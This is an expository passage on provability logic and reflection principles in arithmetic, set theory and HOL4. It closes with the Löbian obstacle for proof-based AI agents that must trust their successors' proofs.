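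PA can define truth for Σ2 formulas, but not for all arithmetical formulas. Berarducci and Mamino use this partial truth predicate to build a Σ2 formula Sat(m, φ, s) that yields every Σ2 relation between φ and s as m varies. The number m codes a model M if Sat(m, φ, s) is true in N exactly when φ is true in M under the assignment s.

The formula MODEL(m) expresses that m codes a model of PA. Its main clauses, for all formulas φ and ψ, terms t and u, and assignments s, are:

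- Sat(m, ¬φ, s) if and only if not Sat(m, φ, s);
- Sat(m, φ ∧ ψ, s) if and only if Sat(m, φ, s) and Sat(m, ψ, s);
- Sat(m, ∃xᵢφ, s) if and only if Sat(m, φ, s′) for some s′ that differs from s at most in the value of xᵢ;
- Sat(m, t = u, s) if and only if t and u have the same value under s;
- if φ is an axiom of PA, then Sat(m, φ, s).

The first four clauses are Tarski's truth conditions. For "value" to make sense, MODEL(m) also requires m to determine the model's operations, so that for any elements a and b exactly one c makes x₀ + x₁ = x₂ true, and likewise for multiplication and successor. These conditions do not refer to proofs or rules of inference. They do not conflict with Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, because Sat(m, φ, s) expresses truth in the model that m codes, not truth in N.

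The new box, written ■ here to keep it apart from □, is defined by

■φ is the sentence ∀m(MODEL(m) → φ is true in the model that m codes).

■φ looks far more complex than □φ. Written out, ■φ is a Π4 sentence, which means it has four alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for every", while □φ has one block.

### A model inside a model

The derivability conditions for ■ depend on one lemma. Let X be a model of PA whose elements are the ordinary numbers, and let y be an element for which MODEL(y) is true in X. Then PA has a model Z in which a sentence φ is true exactly when "φ is true in the model that y codes" is true in X.

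This needs proof because X may be nonstandard. The element y may then be infinite, and so not the code of any Σ2-model in the ordinary sense. The lemma shows that y still describes a genuine model.

To construct Z, put φ on a list of truths, under the assignment s, whenever Sat(y, φ, s) is true in X. The list must obey Tarski's conditions. For negation, the check runs as follows:

1. ¬φ is on the list exactly when Sat(y, ¬φ, s) is true in X.
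2. MODEL(y) is true in X, so this holds exactly when ¬Sat(y, φ, s) is true in X.
3. X is a model, so this holds exactly when Sat(y, φ, s) is not true in X, which means that φ is not on the list.

The other conditions hold for similar reasons. Every axiom of PA is on the list because PA proves that it is an axiom, and the last clause of MODEL(y) then applies in X.

This sketch omits a difficulty with the assignments. Their codes depend on multiplication, which may differ in X from ordinary multiplication, so the same assignment can have different codes inside and outside X. Berarducci and Mamino therefore define a translation between the codes and show, as the existential clause requires, that changing the value of a variable before translating gives the same result as changing it afterwards.

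With the lemma, the derivability conditions follow.

**Condition 1.** Suppose PA does not prove ■φ. Then ■φ is false in some model X of PA, so X has an element y that codes, according to X, a model in which φ is false. By the lemma, φ is false in an actual model of PA, so PA does not prove φ.

**Condition 2.** If φ → ψ and φ are both true in every coded model, so is ψ.

**Condition 3** is easier to prove in its contrapositive form, which says that if a coded model x has an element y that codes a model in which φ is false, then some number z codes such a model directly. The truths of the inner model are statements about y that are true in x, so they form a Σ2 set and have a code z. PA must then prove MODEL(z), which means proving the lemma inside PA. Outside PA, Z only had to cover actual formulas. The formalized version covers everything that satisfies the arithmetical definition of a formula,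 which in a nonstandard model includes infinite elements with infinitely many variables.

Jech's relation < was transitive for the same reason, and condition 3 corresponds to the transitivity of the arrows in GL's frames.

### Whether PA has a Σ2-model

Since ■ meets the three conditions, Löb's theorem applies to it. In particular, PA does not prove ¬■⊥, which now means "PA has a Σ2-model".

PA does not refute this sentence either. To show this, Berarducci and Mamino use the fact that any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms that has models, but no finite ones, has a Σ2-model. The usual proof arranges all step-by-step attempts to describe a model into a tree and finds a simple enough infinite branch. Berarducci and Mamino also give a proof that builds the model as a limit of finite structures, following a 1922 idea of Thoralf Skolem's, which avoids the need for a formal proof system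 here too.

If PA does not prove φ, then PA + ¬φ has a model and therefore a Σ2-model, and a number codes it. So ■φ is false in N. Combined with condition 1 and the soundness of PA, this gives

■φ is true in N if and only if PA proves φ.

If PA refuted the existence of a Σ2-model, it would prove ■⊥. Then ■⊥ would be true in N, and PA would prove ⊥.

PA also proves ■φ ↔ □φ for every φ. Berarducci and Mamino mention this equivalence but do not use it, since they want to avoid formal proofs. PA proves □φ → ■φ by induction on the lines of a proof of φ, each of which is true in every coded model. The converse follows from the theorem of Hilbert and Bernays, which PA proves. If φ has no proof, then PA + ¬φ is consistent and has a Σ2-model, in which φ is false.

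PA proves no such equivalence for Rosser's predicate. Because it does for ■, GL and GLS are the logics of ■ as well.

### Why the semantic box does not give soundness

The first half of that equivalence is a soundness theorem. PA proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of PA is true in every model coded by a number.

Deriving φ from there in PA would require ■φ → φ, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it proves φ. The standard model N is not among the models in question, because by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines its set of truths. It is therefore not a Σ2-model, and no number codes it. Allowing models of complexity Σ3 or Σ100 would still exclude N, since its set of truths is not at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

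As with □, every instance of ■φ → φ is true in N because PA is sound, not because N is one of the models that ■ covers.

In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), reflection fails. No element of such a model satisfies MODEL, so "φ is true in every coded model" holds vacuously for every φ, including 0 = 1. These models correspond to the end worlds in GL's frames.

The undefinability of truth excludes N, which suggests a direct route from Tarski's theorem to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) gives such a derivation without self-reference.

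### Other classes of models in set theory

Set theory can quantify over many more models than PA can, but not over its own universe, because the universe of all sets is not a set. This raises the question of whether everything that follows from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is guaranteed to be true. In *Models as Universes*, Halimi attributes this problem to Kreisel.

In his 1976 paper, Solovay briefly considers two ways of reading the box in set theory. In the first, □φ means φ is true in every transitive model of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). A transitive model is a set that contains all the elements of its elements and whose membership relation is the real one. In the second, □φ means φ is true in every V_κ with κ inaccessible. V_κ is the set of everything that appears before stage κ when one builds the universe by repeatedly taking power sets. An inaccessible κ is an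 uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sizes by taking power sets or unions, and V_κ is then a model of ZFC. ZFC, if consistent, does not prove that an inaccessible κ exists.

Both readings satisfy all of GL's laws and some others. Pakhomov refers to Boolos's book for the detailed proofs. For transitive models, Solovay found a complete and decidable set of axioms. *The complexity of the modal predicate logic of “true in every transitive model of ZF”* (1997) shows that no such axiomatization exists when the modal language has quantifiers.

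The second box, evaluated inside some V_δ, covers only the V_κ with κ < δ. *The modal logic of set-theoretic potentialism and the potentialist maximality principles* (2017) therefore suggests the more accurate slogan "true in all smaller V_κ". If κ is the smallest inaccessible, V_κ contains no inaccessibles, so □⊥ is true in V_κ and reflection fails there.

On this reading, Löb's axiom holds for the same reason it does in GL's frames. If A fails in some smaller V_κ, there is a smallest κ for which it fails, and □A → A is false in that V_κ.

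Any two of these models are comparable, since the one with the smaller κ is an element of the other. This yields a law that GL lacks:

□(□A → B) ∨ □(□B ∧ B → A).

If A first fails at a smaller κ than B does, then B is true in every V_κ that satisfies □A, and the first half holds. Otherwise A is true in every V_κ that satisfies both □B and B, and the second half holds. The formula fails at the root of a GL model shaped like a tree with two end worlds if A is false at both end worlds and B is true at only one of them.

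Aguilera and Pakhomov (2024), in *The Logic of Correct Models*, study models that resemble the universe more closely. For each n, the box [n]φ means that φ is true in all Σₙ₊₁-correct transitive sets. Such a set agrees with the universe on every Σₙ₊₁ statement about its members, where the levels now count quantifiers over sets. Assuming Gödel's axiom V = L, under which all sets belong to a single hierarchy of definable levels, they prove that the valid formulas are exactly the theorems of the logic GLP.3. This logic contains GL's laws and the comparability law for each box, plus laws connecting the boxes.

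The comparability law holds under V = L because every correct set is then a level of the constructible hierarchy, so any two are comparable. ZFC alone does not prove the law. GL's laws for each box hold without V = L, and the usual proof of Löb's theorem carries over unchanged. Reflection is still not valid, even when the models must agree with the universe on statements of high complexity. A smallest Σₙ₊₁-correct set has no Σₙ₊₁-correct set among its elements, so [n]⊥ is true in it.

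### Reflection in HOL4

Reflection becomes provable if φ has the same truth value in one of the models as it has outside them. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) constructs such a model for higher-order logic (HOL), in which every expression has a type and variables can stand for functions as well as individuals. The paper uses HOL4, a program that checks proofs in this logic.

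Fallenstein and Kumar use two copies of HOL. They reason in outer HOL about inner HOL, whose formulas and proofs are treated as data. They start from a machine-checked theorem by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, that everything inner HOL proves is true in all of inner HOL's models. Like PA's theorem about coded models, this theorem is not enough by itself to derive φ.

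The missing model needs a type μ whose elements can serve as sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of μ is strongly inaccessible (the notion of inaccessibility used above) and that μ is larger than HOL's basic type of individuals. From this they derive the set-theoretic axioms that the earlier soundness theorem assumed. They consider this assumption stronger than a model of HOL requires, but set theorists know it well.

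Next, they map the outer types that φ uses into μ, sending different objects to different elements. For a given expression, a program of about 1,800 lines then proves that the inner version has the right value in the model. For example, the value of the inner expression for "the successor of x" is the copy in μ of the actual successor of x. The program starts with variables and constants and works up to the complete sentence. The result is a chain of three steps:

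1. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL.
2. So φ is true in the constructed model.
3. The constructed model matches outer HOL on everything that φ mentions, so φ holds in outer HOL.

The program can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" in this way for any φ that does not mention μ, even if φ is false. When φ is a contradiction, the theorem means that inner HOL is consistent. For a statement φ(v) about numbers, a single theorem can cover every v.

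This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the outer copy of HOL assumes more than the inner one. Inner proofs may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, whereas the reflection theorem requires a large enough μ to exist. Outer HOL with this assumption is related to inner HOL roughly as PA₁ is to PA. But PA₁ includes the reflection schema among its axioms, while Fallenstein and Kumar derive each instance from an assumption about size.

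Trusting inner proofs that also use the large-cardinal assumption requires a second strongly inaccessible size. If φ is "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", then φ mentions μ, and the program would require μ to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. φ can instead use a second type ν, with the outer theorem assuming that μ and ν are both strongly inaccessible and that ν is smaller than μ. In general, trusting inner proofs that assume n nested inaccessibles requires assuming n + 1 of them in the outer theorem.

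Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to repeat the step because a program that replaces itself with new versions may have to rely on proofs about each successor. To cover every n, they need arbitrarily long finite chains of inaccessibles. A Mahlo cardinal, which is inaccessible and has as many inaccessibles below it as it has elements, guarantees a model of HOL with all of these chains.

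## Stronger theories that assert the soundness of weaker ones

Outer HOL proved reflection for inner HOL because it assumed more. In arithmetic, one can take the soundness of PA itself as the extra assumption. PA's language allows three versions, each stronger than the one before:

- *consistency*, the sentence Con(PA);
- *local reflection*, the schema □φ → φ for every sentence φ;
- *uniform reflection*, the schema ∀x(□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)) for every formula φ(x).

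The dot means that the numeral for x replaces the variable, so □φ(ẋ) is about a different sentence for each number x. PA₁ is PA with the local schema.

Local reflection implies consistency, since its instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥. The converse fails. The instance for □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥, which together with Con(PA) implies ¬□□⊥. This means that PA does not refute Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, and therefore does not prove this instance of reflection.

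Uniform reflection adds the step from "every instance of a formula has a proof" to the generalisation. Let A(x) again be "x does not code a proof of ⊥". PA proves ∀x □A(ẋ) because if x does not code such a proof, PA can verify this by calculation, and if x does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Uniform reflection for A then gives ∀x A(x), which is Con(PA).

To show that local reflection does not imply uniform reflection, let P be PA with all true Π1 sentences (those of the form "every number passes this check") as extra axioms. P's axioms are all true, but no machine can recognise them.

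- *P proves every instance of local reflection.* If PA proves φ, so does P, and □φ → φ follows. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, so it is an axiom of P.
- *P does not prove its own consistency.* Arithmetic can define truth for Π1 sentences, and hence provability in P. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that an equivalent notion of provability meets the derivability conditions, so Gödel's second theorem applies.
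- *PA with uniform reflection does prove that P is consistent.* If P were inconsistent, PA would refute some true Π1 sentence. Uniform reflection for the formula "x codes a false Π1 sentence" rules this out.

### Truth up to a fixed level

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate for all arithmetical sentences, but PA has one for each level of complexity. The n in Σn and Πn counts alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is" for Σn and "for every" for Πn. A Σ1 sentence is true if some number satisfies the computable condition in it, and a single arithmetical formula can express this for all Σ1 sentences. A Π2 sentence ∀xσ(x) is true if, for every number x, the Σ1 sentence σ(ẋ) is true. Continuing in this way gives a formula True_n for the Σn sentences, and PA proves True_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every Σn sentence φ.

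The complexity of True_n increases with n, so no single formula covers all levels. The liar sentence for True_n is not a Σn sentence, so True_n doesn't have to classify it correctly, and no contradiction arises.

With such a predicate, reflection for one level becomes a single sentence, "every Σn sentence that PA proves is true". A theory is *n-consistent* if it is consistent with each true Πn sentence. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) lists n-consistency, soundness for Σn sentences and soundness for Πn+1 sentences as equivalent. A theory that proves a false Σn sentence is inconsistent with that sentence's negation, which is a true Πn sentence. A theory that proves a false Πn+1 sentence ∀xσ(x) also proves a false instance of it, which is Σn.

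### Reflection for finite fragments

Let IΣn be PA with induction only for Σn formulas, and write □ₙ for provability in IΣn. For n ≥ 1, a finite list of axioms suffices for IΣn, and every PA proof is a proof in one of these fragments. PA proves □ₙφ → φ for every n and every sentence φ:

1. Suppose that IΣn proves φ. By the cut-elimination theorem, which PA proves, φ also has a proof without detours. Every formula in this proof comes from a part of φ or of an axiom.
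2. All these formulas therefore have complexity at most m, for some m that depends only on n and φ.
3. Induction on the length of the proof shows that each line is true according to the truth predicate for level m.
4. The last line is φ, so φ is true according to that predicate, and hence φ.

Step 1 is necessary because an ordinary proof can pass through formulas of any complexity, and no single truth predicate would cover them all. Step 3 uses induction on a formula containing the truth predicate for level m. PA has this induction axiom, but IΣn may not. Löb's theorem does not rule out this proof, because the box refers to provability in IΣn and PA is the theory proving reflection.

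A shorter proof starts from the fact, recalled in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, that every consistent extension of PA in the same language proves the consistency of each of its finite subtheories. If PA + ¬φ is consistent, it proves that IΣn + ¬φ is consistent, and therefore that IΣn does not prove φ. So PA proves ¬φ → ¬□ₙφ, whose contrapositive is □ₙφ → φ.

PA proves that □φ is equivalent to "for some n, □ₙφ". So why doesn't it prove □φ → φ? That would require the single theorem ∀n(□ₙφ → φ), and PA has only a separate proof for each n, with a truth predicate that becomes more complex as n increases. PA can even prove that all these proofs exist:

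PA proves ∀n □(□ₙφ → φ), with the numeral for n inside the outer box.

Removing the outer box requires uniform reflection for PA. When φ is ⊥, for instance, PA proves Con(IΣ1), Con(IΣ2) and so on, but not ∀n Con(IΣn), which is equivalent to Con(PA). In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), some fragment IΣn proves a contradiction, but n is an infinite element.

### The tower and its ordinals

PA, PA₁ and PA₂ begin a sequence in which each PAₖ₊₁ is PAₖ plus reflection for PAₖ. The union of these theories, PA_ω, does not prove reflection for itself either, so adding reflection for PA_ω gives a stronger theory, PA_ω+1.

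The labels after the finite numbers are ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-orders. A well-order is a linear order with no infinite descending sequence. The first infinite ordinal is ω. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ε₀, which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The theory at a limit ordinal is the union of all the earlier theories.

The reflection axioms for PA_ω must contain a formula that defines the axioms of PA_ω. Many formulas define the same axioms, but PA cannot prove that they do. The tower of theories therefore depends on both the ordinals and how they are encoded for a machine.

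Alan Turing, who introduced these towers in 1939, showed that this choice can build any true Π1 sentence into a consistency statement. Let θ be such a sentence, and consider the axioms described as "all the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if some number is a counterexample to θ". Since θ is true, these are exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency statement written with this description implies θ, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom.

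Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a presentation of ω + 1 along which iterated consistency statements prove it. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that the proof encodes the truth of the sentence into a nonstandard description of PA, which becomes available at stage ω + 1. The consistency statements themselves contribute nothing. Turing called the theorem "of no value" for proving anything, since one has to assume the sentence to know what the description describes.

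### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that iterated local reflection would prove every true arithmetical sentence, but Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. One way to see why the conjecture fails is to use the theory P again. If all theorems of one stage follow from P, so do the local reflection axioms for that stage, by the same two cases as before. Every stage of a sound tower of local reflection therefore proves only theorems of P. The set of theorems of P is arithmetically definable, but by Tarski's theorem the set of arithmetical truths is not, so P does not prove every arithmetical truth.

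Feferman proved the conjecture for uniform reflection, showing that every true arithmetical sentence can be proved by iterating uniform reflection along a presentation of some ordinal. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) traces his proof to the ω-rule, a rule for inferring ∀xθ(x) from the infinitely many premises θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on. Uniform reflection can simulate this rule when a machine can generate proofs of all the premises.

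In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give simpler proofs than Feferman's. One of them starts from a search tree for φ. Each node holds a finite list of sentences, read as the claim that at least one of them is true. The root holds only φ. When the next sentence to analyse is ∀xθ(x), the node has one branch for each of the instances θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on. When it is ∃xθ(x), the search adds the instances to the list one at a time. A branch ends when its list contains a true statement without quantifiers or connectives, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Every branch ends if φ is true. Otherwise, some branch continues forever and contains only false sentences.

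We arrange the nodes in a line so that each node comes after all its descendants, and iterate uniform reflection along this line. When a node splits ∀xθ(x) into its instances, earlier stages prove each branch's list, and uniform reflection combines these proofs into a proof of the list with ∀xθ(x). At the end of the line, the tower proves φ.

Löb's theorem is enough to prove this for all nodes together, without induction along the line. Suppose PA proves that, for every node a, if PA proves the claim for all nodes before a, then the claim holds for a. Then PA also proves that if PA proves the claim for all nodes, the claim holds for all nodes. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the claim for all nodes. Ulf Schmerl introduced this method, called reflexive induction.

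The argument never uses the truth of φ. If φ is false, the tower along its search tree still proves φ, but the line is not a well-order and the tower is unsound. Knowing that the tower proves only truths requires knowing that the line is a well-order, which it is exactly when φ is true. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a method for finding truths. Choosing a single path through the ordinal presentations in advance doesn't avoid the problem. Some paths do prove all arithmetical truths, but Walsh reports Feferman's conclusion that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

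Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues show that an order of type ωⁿ + 1 suffices for any true Π2n+1 sentence, but that some true Π2n sentence has no proof along any order of type ωⁿ or less. These bounds are for computable orders that PA can prove to be linear. Every true arithmetical sentence therefore has a proof along an order of type below ω^ω if the presentation can be chosen freely, so the length of the tower is a poor measure of a theorem's depth.

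### Slow consistency

Con(PA) is not the smallest addition that strengthens PA. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann used a computable function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove it has a value for every input. The *slow consistency* of PA is the statement

∀n(F(n) has a value → Con(IΣn)).

F has a value for every input, so this condition makes no difference in N. But PA cannot remove the condition, and PA with slow consistency lies strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* shows that slow consistency, as originally defined, must be iterated ε₀ times to reach Con(PA). A small shift of index in the definition reduces this to ω, and another variant needs only two iterations.

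Ordinary consistency is still the smallest step in one sense. Suppose a computable operation strengthens every consistent sentence φ, but never beyond φ ∧ Con(PA + φ), and stronger inputs give outputs at least as strong. Walsh reports a theorem he proved with Antonio Montalbán that for every true sentence there is a stronger true sentence at which the operation agrees with ordinary consistency. Slow consistency agrees with ordinary consistency at any φ from which PA can prove that F always has a value.

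### Chains that descend forever

The tower starts from PA and goes up. An agent whose successors need ever weaker theories could use an endless descending sequence, in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that whether such a sequence can exist depends on whether PA can prove that it descends.

**Theorem.** There is no computably enumerable sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of consistent theories extending PA, each with computably enumerable axioms, for which PA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

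The final condition is essential, because they also showed that there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). For that sequence, PA cannot prove the general statement.

The following proof is due to Pakhomov and Walsh. Let D be the sentence "some machine lists a sequence of this kind whose first theory is consistent". The aim is to show that PA + D proves its own consistency. Reason in PA + D:

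1. Take such a sequence and remove T₀.
2. PA proves that the remaining sequence descends. T₀ extends PA, so T₀ proves this too, and it also proves that PA proves it.
3. T₀ proves that T₁, the first theory of the remaining sequence, is consistent.
4. T₀ therefore proves D. Since T₀ is consistent and extends PA, PA + D is consistent.

By Gödel's second theorem, PA + D is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes D, and no such sequence exists.

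Albert Visser constructed a computable sequence that avoids this argument. Let Tₙ be PA with uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF, in which case Tₙ is PA. The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma justifies it. If ZF is consistent, the exception never occurs, and each theory in the infinite sequence asserts the soundness of the next.

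The consistency of T₀ follows from Gödel's second theorem. ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, the sequence eventually reaches PA, so T₀ contains only finitely many rounds of reflection and is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify this by calculation and so prove its own consistency, contradicting the theorem. But Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, so they prove some false Σ1 sentences.

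Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computably enumerable sequence of 2-consistent theories has each member proving the 2-consistency of the next, even if PA cannot prove that the sequence descends. The statement that the sequence descends is a Π2 sentence, so if it is true, T₀ is consistent with it, and the argument does not need PA to prove it. Such sequences do exist for 1-consistency.

Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a machine with access to the halting problem could list a 2-consistent sequence. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how one encodes the sequence. If a formula specifies which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, some descending sequence has a Π1 definition. If the formula instead gives a program that lists the nth theory's axioms, no descending sequence has a Σ2 definition, provided each theory proves that the next program exists.

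### GLP, one box for each level

Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP has infinitely many boxes, [0], [1], [2] and so on. In arithmetic, [n]φ means that φ follows from PA together with all true Πn sentences. So [0] is the ordinary box, and [1] is provability in P. The dual ⟨n⟩φ, short for ¬[n]¬φ, means that PA + φ is n-consistent. Each box obeys the axioms and rules of GL, and two further laws connect the boxes:

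- [m]φ → [n]φ, if m ≤ n;
- ⟨m⟩φ → [n]⟨m⟩φ, if m < n.

The first law holds because a higher-numbered box allows more axioms. The second holds because ⟨m⟩φ is a Πm+1 sentence, so if it is true, it is one of the axioms that [n] allows.

From these laws one can derive every finite iteration of consistency from 1-consistency. Suppose ⟨1⟩⊤ and ⟨0⟩A. The second law gives [1]⟨0⟩A, which together with ⟨1⟩⊤ gives ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩A. The first law then gives ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩A. Starting from ⟨0⟩⊤ and repeating the argument gives ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and so on.

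Lev Beklemishev used this to build a notation system for ordinals out of reflection principles. Its terms are strings such as ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤, and α comes before β if GLP proves β → ⟨0⟩α. All the finite iterations of ⟨0⟩ come before ⟨1⟩⊤, which therefore represents ω, and the system represents the ordinals below ε₀. One can then measure a theory by how many times consistency must be iterated over a weak base theory to obtain the theory's Π1 theorems. PA has the value ε₀, and PA + Con(PA) has the value ε₀·2.

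This comes close to the measure of depth that Turing wanted, but it requires fixing a natural notation system beforehand, and it works only for theories whose Π1 theorems can be matched by iterated consistency statements. Walsh considers it an open question whether any precise property distinguishes Beklemishev's notations from ones that give wrong answers.

GLP is harder to study than GL because possible-worlds models are not enough for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even GLB, Japaridze's logic with two boxes, is not the logic of any class of frames. Beklemishev and others showed in 2009 that GLB is complete for topological models, in which ◇A is true at the limit points of the set where A is true.

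### Nested boxes for different theories

GLP gives each level its own symbol, while Amirhossein Akbar Tabatabai's *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* uses a single box whose meaning depends on its position. A *provability model* consists of a model M of arithmetic and a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …. Inner boxes refer to earlier theories and outer boxes to later ones, so □□p can mean "T₁ proves that T₀ proves p".

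On this reading, S4's theorem □(□⊥ → ⊥), which caused trouble for provability in PA, means that T₁ proves the consistency of T₀. The tower of reflection principles makes this true. Different conditions on the theories, all evaluated in M, give different logics:

| Condition on the theories | Resulting logic |
|---|---|
| none | K4, which has the distribution axiom and □A → □□A |
| each Tₙ is consistent, and Tₙ₊₁ proves this | KD4, which adds ¬□⊥ |
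| each Tₙ is sound, and Tₙ₊₁ proves reflection for Tₙ | S4 |
| all the theories are the same | GL |
| all the theories are the same, and sound | GLS |

The hierarchy gives exactly S4, whereas strong provability gave the larger logic S4Grz. Löb's axiom fails in the hierarchy because T₁ proves "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every A, including sentences that neither theory proves. Löb's theorem for T₁ concerns T₁'s own provability predicate, but no box here refers to the theory in which it appears.

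No provability model fits any extension of KD45, a logic often used for belief, which includes the law ¬□A → □¬□A. This law fails in N when the theories are consistent. If it held, T₁ would prove, for every sentence that T₀ does not prove, that T₀ does not prove it. An algorithm could then decide whether T₀ proves a given sentence by searching T₀ for a proof of the sentence and T₁ for a proof that T₀ does not prove it. But no algorithm decides provability in a consistent theory that contains PA.

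## Agents that must trust their successors' proofs

In the hierarchies above, a mathematician decides which theories to trust. A program that hands its work to another program may have to make that decision itself. If both programs act only on proofs, the first must prove that it can rely on the second's proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this situation in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, defines a "tiling" agent as one whose decision rule approves building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

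### An agent that acts on proofs

The agent has a theory T, a goal G and a finite list of possible actions. T contains PA and enough information about the agent's surroundings to express G, which might be "the reactor never overheats". For each action b, let b also stand for the sentence "the agent performs b". The agent follows one rule:

perform b only if T proves b → G.

The agent can build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. Leaving its own code unchanged also counts, because the agent at the next moment is then an identical successor.

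The question of trust doesn't arise in many formal models of agents, because they place the agent outside its environment and assume that its later versions will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in treating the agent as part of its environment. The agent must then predict the behaviour of its later versions, just as it must for anything else in the world.

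The parent must prove "build → G" in T before it builds the successor. The natural proof has five lines, where c ranges over the successor's possible actions and □_T′ means provability in T′.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | build → the successor performs some action c | assumption about the surroundings |
| 2 | c → □_T′(c → G), for each c | the successor's code |
| 3 | □_T′(c → G) → (c → G), for each c | trust in T′ |
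| 4 | c → G, for each c | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | build → G | lines 1 and 4 |

Line 3 is the reflection schema for T′, restricted to sentences about the successor's actions. If T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem T proves line 3 for an action c only if it already proves c → G. The derivation therefore works only when T can prove line 4 without it, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

Adding line 3 to T as an axiom for every sentence, with T as its own T′, gives the theory S from the discussion of Löb's theorem. S is inconsistent, so an agent that uses it can prove that any action achieves any goal.

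Fallenstein and Soares reach the same point with a more flexible agent. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests other actions. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. An outside observer who believes T is sound can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either follows the fallback or does something that T proves to be at least as good.

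The agent cannot repeat this argument for a successor that uses T, because the argument assumes that T is sound. If T proved the general statement it needs, "for every action, if T proves that the action is at least as good as the new fallback, then it is", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

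### The Vingean principle

Löb's theorem leaves one way to approve a successor that uses the same theory. If T proves c → G separately for every action the successor might take, line 4 holds and line 3 is unnecessary. This is feasible for a thermostat with two settings, but if the successor is supposed to find better actions than its parent can, the parent would have to do the successor's work in advance.

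An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot work out each choice the successor will make, so it has to approve the successor by reasoning abstractly about how it chooses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds greater than one's own. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did, but they knew from its code that it chose moves in order to win.

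The principle also rules out some familiar planning methods, such as backward induction, which works out the best decision at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the present. An agent that could do this for its whole future would already be as capable as its later versions, so the model would not describe self-improvement.

The principle allows the parent to know line 2, because the parent can read in the code that the successor performs c only with a proof of c → G, whatever c turns out to be. Line 3 is the step from the existence of that proof to the truth of c → G, so the parent seems to need a general soundness statement, at least for sentences of this form. Restricting the statement to these sentences helps a good deal when the parent and successor use different theories, but not when they share one, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence individually.

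### Three agents in a row

The simplest way to satisfy line 3 is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let agents A₂, A₁ and A₀ use PA₂, PA₁ and PA, where the axioms of PA₁ include the reflection schema for PA, and those of PA₂ include the reflection schema for PA₁. To keep the example within arithmetic, suppose that facts about the reactor are facts about a computation that PA can describe.

1. A₀ finds a proof in PA that closing a certain valve achieves G, and closes it.
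2. A₁, deciding earlier whether to build A₀, has no idea that A₀ will close the valve. It can prove that A₀ performs an action c only if □(c → G). PA₁ has the axiom □(c → G) → (c → G), so it proves c → G for each c, and therefore "building A₀ achieves G".
3. A₂, deciding earlier still, cannot predict whether A₁ will build A₀ or do something else. It can prove that A₁ performs an action d only if □₁(d → G), where □₁ means provability in PA₁. PA₂ has reflection for PA₁, so it proves d → G for each d. It approves A₁.

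A₀ and PA do not appear in step 3, because A₂ only has to trust whatever A₁ proves. But A₁ could not have used this argument to approve a copy of itself. It would have needed □₁(c → G) → (c → G), which PA₁ proves only if it also proves c → G.

A₀ cannot approve a copy of itself either. It could approve a successor restricted to one of the fragments IΣₙ, since PA proves reflection for each of them, but that successor would again reason in a weaker system than its predecessor.

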